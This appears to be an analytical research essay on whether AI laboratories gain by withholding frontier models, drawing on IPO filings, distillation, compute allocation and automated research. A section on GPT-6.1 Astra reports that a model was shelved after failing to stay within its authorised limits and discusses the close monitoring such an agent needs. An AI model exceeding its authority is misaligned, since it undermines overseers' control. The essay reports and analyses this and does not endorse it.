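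OpenAI is not yet listed. It announced a confidential IPO filing in June 2026 because it expected the news to leak (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Its valuation was then $852 billion (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). OpenAI can still give its investors figures in private. That autumn, it told them that about 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, were paying for the service, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

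Private figures can confuse outsiders. In late September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said annualized revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of that month, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's measure adds subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Different ways of counting may therefore explain some of the gap, and published accounts would make it easier to tell whether they do.

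Outside evaluators can test a private model and publish the results to everyone at once. This can replace a release as a signal if the evaluators choose the tests and the laboratory can't suppress a bad result. Evaluators often have too little time and access to test a model thoroughly. Zvi notes from the prospectus that Anthropic still intends to embed evaluators in the company, which should give them more of both. But such evaluators concentrate on abilities and dangers, so an investor who wants to know whether insurers would use the model to process claims would still have to ask the insurers.

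### Money before a model

Investors have given billions of dollars to laboratories that had released nothing. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of about $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion.

The investors relied heavily on the founders' reputations. Ilya Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, before he joined OpenAI, and Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it launched ChatGPT. Much of their reputation came from systems that the public had used, so OpenAI's earlier releases helped two of its competitors raise money. The investors may also have seen private research plans or results, which outsiders cannot assess.

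They didn't need to be confident of success either. A 2.6 percent chance of Safe Superintelligence becoming worth $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's most recent valuation, would justify a price of $32 billion even if the company were otherwise worth nothing. This calculation ignores the time it would take and the new shares the company would issue. An investor can believe a famous scientist has that chance of success without seeing a demonstration.

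These sums are small beside what the largest laboratories raise. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, before its public offering, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Safe Superintelligence's first two rounds came to about 2 percent of that, and no laboratory has yet raised $100 billion on its founders' reputation alone. Comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect of releasing models, because Anthropic also had billions in revenue and Safe Superintelligence may not have wanted more money.

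### What DeepSeek's release changed

DeepSeek's release of R1 changed investors' beliefs more visibly than any other release, although they had mostly ignored the laboratory before. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, shares of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, fell by 17 percent. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. Investors had assumed that competitive models would require ever more of Nvidia's chips, and R1 made them doubt it.

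Anyone could test how good R1 was, and anyone with the hardware could measure what it cost to run, but they couldn't check what it had cost to develop. DeepSeek reported in its paper on V3, the model from which it built R1, that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many commentators treated this as the cost of the whole model, so investors were reacting partly to a number that no one could confirm from the release. Nvidia's shares later more than recovered.

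Microsoft could test R1 for itself, and added it to its cloud catalogue within ten days of its release. It didn't have to negotiate for access because DeepSeek had published the weights under a permissive licence. A private demonstration by a little-known company in Hangzhou would probably not have had the same effect. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a release is worth most to a strong laboratory that investors don't yet believe in. DeepSeek gained little funding, though, because it belonged to a hedge fund and was not looking for outside investors.

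### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

A prospectus can make claims about private matters credible because investors can sue the company over false statements in it. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees, by Zvi's reading, and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over 12 months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. According to Mint, it also disclosed that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September. Customers can't tell from using Claude how well it works inside Anthropic.

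Some investors mainly wanted to know who controls Anthropic, which no release could have settled. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had scored the company's governance at 8.0 but expected the prospectus to move the score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on how much control the founders kept.

Anthropic's prospectus treats releases partly as a source of risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will identify the right capabilities to restrict. The New Republic notes that Anthropic might also discover some abilities only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Shareholders therefore bear the cost of the failures that a developer learns from. Zvi points out that the document also discusses the data-retention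 rule that Fable's customers had objected to.

Risk warnings are weaker evidence than the audited figures, because listing a risk takes little effort and helps protect a company from lawsuits. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings, says that companies commonly disclose a great many risks. But Anthropic also disclosed that it had already delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect it better against theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.

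Investors still bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic shares in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares this record with the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the first day of trading that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and resist business pressure. The prospect of delays evidently did not stop the sale, but it may have lowered the price. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims, compared with talk of $2 trillion in early October.

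Anthropic's share price shows little about how investors react to individual releases. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Within two weeks they had dropped below the offer price of $83 and climbed to almost $121. A rise of a few percent after a new model came out would be hard to distinguish from movements of that size.

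### When a release disappoints

A laboratory can't control what people conclude from a model it releases. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, and then stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. Hindustan Times reports that people familiar with the matter blamed this largely on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2, and that some investors had become more worried about the company's finances. dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* reports that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell sharply after the news, and that Altman no longer planned to list the company that year.

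OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, while dpa-AFX mentions a round of $20 billion at the same valuation. The unnamed sources linked GPT-6.2 to the flat sales, but not directly to the lower valuation. Investors had also become nervous about AI companies in general, and OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic. The reduced valuation was still 47 percent above March's.

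OpenAI might have avoided some of this by not releasing GPT-6.2, although GPT-6 would then have had to compete with newer models for longer. The 722 manuscripts, which came out in October before the round closed, had also given investors unusually strong evidence of what OpenAI could do in private, yet investors still paid less than OpenAI had asked.

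## What edge does a laboratory gain by keeping a model in-house?

OpenAI can use the model behind its 722 manuscripts for its own research whether or not it releases the model to customers. Keeping a model in-house therefore gives a laboratory an edge only by denying rivals what they would gain from its release and by freeing the chips that customers would have used. Rivals could use a released model in their own research, study its behaviour to learn what is possible, or distil it.

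### Rivals as customers

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025), OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code to test GPT-5 before its launch. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude with its own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to build competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI called its use of Claude industry standard, and Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

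OpenAI's engineers found a competitor's model useful even though OpenAI had strong models of its own at the time. Such a comparison shows a developer which tasks a rival has already solved, so it can aim its own training at them. But nobody has shown how much GPT-5 benefited from Claude, and OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after the announcement, so the ban came too late to affect it much. Anthropic also excluded a rival without withdrawing Claude from everyone else, but a contract can do this only when the laboratory knows who the customer is.

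Laboratories treat information about their models as valuable to competitors. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text they have not seen, a standard measure of pretraining progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A public model reveals much more than one such measurement per generation, because competitors can measure its speed, collect its mistakes and find out which hard tasks have become possible.

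### Distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach. For a service that handles a billion exchanges a day, as in the earlier worked example, the campaign would be less than 2 percent of one day's traffic.

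In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested in such campaigns by around 90 to 99 percent. The defences concentrate on Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, because it is more useful for training than the answer alone. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three measures: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans, usage caps and charges for people who keep trying.

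These are the company's own estimates, and the remaining data could still be useful. If a campaign the size of February's shrank by the same proportions, between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges would still get through. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls this route elusive. The laboratory sees no suspicious requests in that case, because ordinary customers made them all.

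The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the classifier's false-positive rate as less than 0.1 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a classifier screening a billion legitimate requests a day would wrongly block a million of them.

Better protection at one laboratory may just send distillers to another. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, and sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed them towards OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions that these claims rest mostly on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support them. Moonshot has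 previously denied developing its models through distillation. OpenAI was more specific in September, when it disclosed that it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users, going back to July.

Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it more reliably than any classifier does. However, most of the laboratories accused of distillation were behind the American leaders, so preventing it mainly delays followers. It gives Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI, which can generate good reasoning data with its own models.

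### How much computing power do customers take?

It is hard to establish how laboratories divide computing power between research and customers, because they publish so little about it. Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, but that figure doesn't cover customer use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how much computing power they use for AI development, safety research and customers, and wants outside auditors to check the figures.

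A related proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), gives a hypothetical example of such a report. In it, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, 19 percent to serve customers, and the rest for safeguards, other research and idle chips. If this company stopped serving customers altogether, it could give capabilities research about 30 percent more computing power (19 ÷ 64). The size of this edge depends on how the company divided its computing power to begin with.

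That is a substantial gain, but growth would soon provide as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company that kept pace would have 30 percent more chips in less than three months. Withholding only its best model would also free less than the full 19 percent, since the company would still have to run a weaker one for its customers. And if it gave up sales, it might be unable to buy the next batch of chips.

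The trade-off between releasing a model and keeping it in-house matters more when chips are scarce. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included an estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Under those conditions, a popular new model takes chips from the laboratory's other work. The laboratory can limit this by raising prices or capping usage instead of cancelling the release.

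Larsen and Dean want companies to move computing power the other way, from research to customers, to slow AI development. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year, though they are not very confident in the details. Their proposal rests on the same premise as Gwern's argument, that a chip used to answer customers contributes little to the next model.

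### How much do internal models speed up research?

The value of denying rivals a model depends on how much the model helps researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, on which AI plays no part at level 0 and does large pieces of the work under close direction at level 3. At level 4 AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement.

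Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to dismiss as noise, but a consistent error in the grading could make the percentages too high or too low.

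The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. The overall speedup depends mostly on how much Claude helps with work it doesn't lead. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude also doubled the speed of another 64 percent of the work, research would take 42 percent of the original time, making it about 2.4 times as fast.

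Steps other than writing code can hold up research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, however quickly an agent writes the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

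Surveys of staff give higher numbers. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of roughly 4. Anthropic nevertheless argued that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity increase about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and understands a model by the AI Futures Project to imply about eight times. On those estimates, a true fourfold speed-up would be most of what is needed to double progress, which is one reason to doubt that self-reported productivity gains mean what they appear to.

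Another approach is to look for faster progress in the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* uses Anthropic's version of the trend and finds a gain of roughly 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. A gain of that size would previously have taken about six months. But the size of the acceleration depends on where the new trend begins. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it begins with Opus 4.6, though the second figure depends almost entirely on Mythos.

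A larger model or a better training run could produce such a jump without any help from AI in the research. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained doubling in the rate at which its models improve. Anthropic has better information than any outsider, but it is judging itself. Its two findings are compatible, because Claude can lead a quarter of the work while the models improve at less than twice the old rate.

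### Does the advantage feed on itself?

A modest acceleration could still matter if each better model helped to build another that was better by more. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether this is happening. In their simplified condition, AI progress keeps accelerating without additional people or chips when

*return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1*

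The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. (A model twice as efficient needs half the computing power to reach the same capability.) Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set this term at 1. They put the third term at 6.5, which means doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. The middle term must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point of capability has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

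Their rough estimate is 9 percent, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. An improvement then leads to another about 0.6 times as large, which leads to one 0.36 times as large, and so on, so the loop helps but eventually dies out. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this is uncertain and think the figure has been rising.

They also suggest another way to estimate the middle term, which gives a lower answer. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by 0.15 to 0.3, which represents how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. If that share were 10 percent, each point would raise productivity by only 1.5 to 3 percent. The true share is unknown. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold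 in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

These estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much a private lead helps. Suppose a laboratory keeps its models in-house for four months. The Epoch index was rising by about 15 points a year before Mythos, so the laboratory's researchers would have a model about five points better than the public one. Suppose also that its rivals have as many people and chips but can use only public models, and that algorithms improve in proportion to research productivity. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so algorithms account for about 42 percent of progress.

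| Gain in research productivity per point | Productivity advantage from a five-point lead | Additional lead after four months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5% | 8% | 4 days |
| 3% | 16% | 8 days |
| 9% | 54% | 4 weeks |
| 15% | 101% | 7 weeks |

A four-month lead would grow to about five months under the researchers' estimate of 9 percent, and would hardly grow at all under the lower estimates. The calculation leaves out the chips saved by serving fewer customers. It also assumes a proportional effect on algorithms, which is generous because research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Finally, it assumes that rivals have no strong private models. If they do, the relevant lead is smaller than five points.

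### The fast follower

Parker Whitfill, a METR researcher and one of Cunningham's co-authors, has questioned whether automated research would secure a leader's position. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a competitor could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and overtake OpenAI without having paid to develop the previous two models. Whitfill doubted that OpenAI could prevent this legally or technically.

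OpenAI could keep GPT-8 from its competitor by using it internally and selling a weaker model, or a narrow product that is good at one kind of work. Even delaying the release by four months would help, because OpenAI could start using GPT-8 to develop GPT-9 four months before the competitor could. The more a model contributes to research, the more that head start matters, so Whitfill's objection becomes a reason to withhold the model.

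Several things weaken the argument that a laboratory should keep a model in-house so that rivals can't use it to build their own. A rival would still need chips, data and people who can run a very large training job. If it pays for access, the leader can set the price and limit the volume. The leader can also make the public version less useful for building rival models, as Anthropic does with the safeguards on AI development in Fable 5.1. Those safeguards have to distinguish work on a rival frontier model from ordinary machine learning, and much of the code looks the same.

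Withholding also works only if no one else releases an equally good model. If Anthropic kept its next model private while OpenAI sold one of similar ability, a trailing competitor would use OpenAI's instead. Anthropic would have given up the benefits of release and denied that competitor almost nothing. Each leading laboratory might prefer that all of them withhold, but each would gain customers by being the only one to release. A laboratory with a clear lead has a much better reason to withhold than one of three roughly equal companies.

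Theft could also undo the strategy of keeping a model in-house. Someone who copied the weights would have the whole model, including abilities that the public version lacks, and could run it without limits or monitoring. Withholding the model stops people from reaching it as customers, but they could still break into the laboratory's computers.

### Improvements in reserve

Gwern made a different case for withholding in a comment that predates the one about o1. A laboratory that never releases its best model to the public might still be too far ahead for competitors to catch up. Gwern imagined a company deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a model that would be the best on the market. If the leaders have something better ready, they can release it or cut their prices as soon as the newcomer arrives. The newcomer ends up third, with a product that nobody has a reason to buy. According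 to Gwern, Intel once kept AMD in check this way because it had improvements it could release whenever a competitor became a threat.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a challenger would earn $30 billion if it succeeded and puts its chance of success at 50 percent. Its expected earnings are $15 billion, so spending $10 billion to compete makes sense. If it learns that the leader is holding back a much better model and lowers its estimate to 20 percent, its expected earnings fall to $6 billion and it stays out.

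A model held in reserve can discourage a challenger only if the challenger knows about it, although a secret model can still help the leader respond. OpenAI's recent publications would serve as a deterrent. The 722 manuscripts demonstrated an unreleased model's mathematical ability, and Zvi points out that the pretraining measurements show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. OpenAI, however, said it published the measurements because it wants laboratories to agree on shared safety standards.

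There is little sign so far that holding improvements in reserve has discouraged competitors. SpaceX still bought Cursor to catch up in programming, and Meta spent more after Llama 4. These companies may expect the market to grow so much that even third place is worth having. An unreleased improvement also loses its value if others match it before its release.

### How long the edge lasts

Researchers take ideas with them when they change laboratories. Those who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic could not lawfully take code or weights, but they remembered which experiments had failed, which can save a new employer months of work. A single conversation can also reveal an idea, which is presumably why Anthropic told its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR's embedded evaluators.

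Competitors also make the same discoveries independently. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad came two days apart, so secrecy about the models gave neither company much of a lead in mathematics. Anthropic thought competitors might match Mythos within a year.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. This estimate compares public models, so it includes whatever the developers of open models learned by distilling or studying their competitors' products. If the leaders withheld their models, the gap would probably widen, but not indefinitely, because the followers would still have their own research, new recruits and published papers. Keeping a discovery secret for four months is more useful when AI speeds up research, since the laboratory can do more in that time. But the same speed-up helps any competitor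 with a good internal model make the discovery sooner.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Laboratories sometimes keep a frontier model private without having planned to. In late September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's motive was safety, so the case is not evidence that the company withholds models to gain an edge.

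After shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could still use the model internally to write solutions for a successor to train on, as Gwern suggested for o1, or to grade other models' answers and write harder test questions. It is unclear whether OpenAI did any of this, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra contributed to GPT-6.2, which the company released later that autumn.

The fault that stopped the release also limits what OpenAI can do with the model in-house. An agent that exceeds its authority would need close monitoring if it worked as a researcher with access to the company's code and servers. Having it write solutions without tools is much safer, although the successor trained on them could still learn bad habits. A solution can pass every test yet include a step that nobody authorised, and a filter that checks only the result would let it into the training data.

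## Does automated research make the benefits of release less important?

Most of a laboratory's gains from a release come from people outside the laboratory. Users supply tasks and complaints, recruits bring ideas, and investors pay for chips. If AI systems do much of the research, the laboratory may need fewer of these people. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, so some benefits of release may have started to shrink.

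*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that companies have strong incentives to use their most capable systems internally, because automating scarce expertise gives them an advantage too valuable to give up. The paper cites Sam Altman's goals for OpenAI to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in September that it had reached the first goal, although this was its own assessment and people still set the company's research priorities.

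### What AI researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked whether companies would release AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research or keep them internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or the government, or expected something in between.

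The table shows how many of the 25 interviews contained each reason:

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---:|
| Internal use | Keeping a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Internal use | Limited computing power | 10 |
| Internal use | Security, and stopping the technology from spreading | 6 |
| Public release | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Public release | Government intervention | 7 |
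| Public release | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| Public release | Value of uses outside the laboratory | 4 |
| Public release | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, so a laboratory would do better to use its chips for research than to rent them to customers. A start-up founder thought people overrate the chances of secrecy. The founder said laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue.

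The listed reasons for release do not include user data or hiring. The closest is the value of outside uses. One frontier researcher said that laboratories know far less about every other field than they do about AI, and so have a vast incentive to trade with the rest of the world. But the researcher meant selling AI to experts in other fields, and did not mention training on how those experts use it. Five interviewees named data as a possible limit on automated research, but apparently they did not see public release as the way to get it.

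The omission is only weak evidence that data and hiring don't matter. The interview question gave "making money" and research as examples of what companies might do with such a model, which may have steered people towards revenue and computing power. The counts also don't measure how much weight people gave each reason.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who accepted may be unusually interested in the subject. Ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. One researcher developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants into those who expected internal use and those who expected release. The summary also gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for participants who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. This count is probably looser, since a company can reserve its best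 system and still sell a weaker one.

### The case that the benefits shrink

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests three reasons why laboratories don't already build their best models in secret: some founders like releasing products, a successful product makes it easier to hire people, and investors care about growth in users and revenue. It then considers whether these reasons would still apply during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace.

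Customers would matter less to a laboratory with automated scientists, because it would use those scientists mainly to speed up its own research. It could still sell weaker or narrower models. Hiring would also matter less as AI agents took on more complex work. The laboratory might replace many junior researchers and have a very small team of scientists direct thousands of AI workers. Founders who like releasing products might change their minds once secrecy seemed to offer faster progress.

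According to the post, funding is harder to replace. The post's extrapolated cost for an intelligence explosion ranges from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. It is unclear whether private investors would pay that much for models they had never seen.

The post calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and is presented as a set of opinions, not a rigorous analysis. It is also about hiding the acceleration itself, which is much harder than withholding a model. A laboratory that only withholds its best model can still show investors what the model produces, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts, so it has less trouble raising money.

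The post also lists, but never really answers, the objection that training powerful models might require interaction with customers, in which case the laboratory would have to serve them an up-to-date model.

### Models that learn on the job

Today's models don't learn from their work as an employee does. A model can read notes from an earlier session, but its weights stay the same. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an August 2026 essay by its host, Dwarkesh Patel, compares this to a line of students who each get one attempt at the saxophone and then write notes for the next student. Nobody in the line will play well on the first try, however good the notes are. Continual learning would let a model build up skill by changing its weights as it works.

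Patel had set out the idea in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Copies of one model would do different jobs throughout the economy and learn from them as people do, but unlike people they could combine what they had learned. He thought the result might look like an intelligence explosion even if the models never automated AI research. In this scenario usage data would matter far more, because models would be trained mainly through use.

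In the 2026 essay, Patel predicts that if models learned from use, laboratories would feel pressure to release their smartest models earlier. He points out that Anthropic had used Mythos internally since February but released it publicly only in June. With a model that learned from use, that delay would have meant giving up four months of learning, and a competitor with a worse model could have caught up by releasing first.

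That would depend on how quickly each model learned. Suppose the competitor's model starts five points behind on some scale of ability and gains two points a month from public use. If the private model learned nothing, the competitor would be three points ahead after four months. If the private model gained one point a month from the laboratory's own staff and agents, it would still be one point ahead. To catch up in four months, the competitor's model would have to gain at least 1.25 points a month more than the private one. Mythos also had about 50 outside partners from April, so Anthropic would not have gone the whole four months without outside use.

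There is a limit to what more users can add. In a December 2025 essay, from which a reader quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel himself expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He guessed that learning might follow a power law in the number of copies at work:

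*total learning = constant × Nᵇ*

*N* is the number of copies and *b* is less than 1. If *b* were 0.1, a million copies would learn only about twice as much as a thousand, and a restricted release might be enough. If *b* were 0.3, they would learn about eight times as much. The reader replied that many jobs involve many different rare situations, which an AI has to handle before it can replace a person rather than just help one. A laboratory that wants to automate whole jobs therefore has more reason to seek mass use than one that wants to sell an assistant.

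Customers also have to let the laboratory learn from their work. Patel expects laboratories to subsidise customers who share their sessions and perhaps to refuse their best models to those who don't. So far things have moved the other way. Within three months of introducing a requirement merely to store business customers' data, Anthropic dropped it. Companies may agree to let only their own private copies of a model learn from their work. That would not help the laboratory's research unless it could combine the changes from many copies, which Patel says may be technically harder.

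Learning from experience doesn't always require customers. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, predicted that AI systems would learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. One of their examples was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, without needing any users. Customers become important when the work involves people, or equipment and records that the laboratory doesn't have.

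It is uncertain when models will learn in this way. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel did not expect a solution within the next few years, while Dario Amodei was more optimistic. In August 2026 Patel still described continual learning as yet to come. Meanwhile, laboratories teach models one skill at a time, using purchased environments for tasks such as browsing the web and building financial models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) finds it odd to believe both that this approach is worth scaling up and that a human-like learner is close, because such a learner would make the approach obsolete.

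### AI research as its own source of data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of outside data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because an AI that automates AI research already does the work it needs to improve at inside the laboratory. If it is bad at designing experiments, the laboratory can watch it fail, run the experiments, write better tests and have human experts correct it.

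The article divides the future into three phases, in which AI first comes to match people at AI research, then rapidly improves AI software inside data centres, and finally learns thousands of other jobs. Data and public releases matter differently in each phase.

Forethought accepts that a shortage of data might significantly delay the first phase, which is where laboratories are now. They have plenty of code but few records that show good research judgement. To fill this gap, they might record researchers' screens or build training environments for many kinds of research task. Releasing their best model would add little of this data, because few public users develop frontier models.

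Two problems slow the second phase, and users cannot help much with either. First, AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples, but nothing comparable will exist for the methods they invent themselves. A laboratory would have to generate that material or find ways for systems to learn from less of it. Second, training data gets harder to improve once it is better than anything top human experts can produce.

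Forethought argues that these delays would not prevent progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they will take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each will still take two-thirds as long as the one before. This pattern holds only if the percentage delay stays about the same from step to step. If it grew, later steps might take longer than earlier ones. Forethought has not measured the overall effect, but would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

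In the third phase the laboratory needs data on ordinary work, which it might by then be able to collect quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, the laboratory would have more than 300 years of experience to train a model on. A model that learns as efficiently as a person would need far less data than today's models do. Companies could let a model learn from their private records under an exclusive contract, to keep their competitors from benefiting. The laboratory could therefore keep its best model private while it automated research, and get the rest of the data later.

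That plan depends on AI discovering a much more efficient way of learning by practising on digital tasks, and on this method then working in hospitals and factories. Forethought points out that general learning methods often transfer well. AlphaZero learned several games with one method, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. But these methods needed huge amounts of data. No method can yet learn any job from a few examples, so a laboratory that stopped releasing its best models today would be relying on inventing one.

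### Failures, and showing people what AI can do

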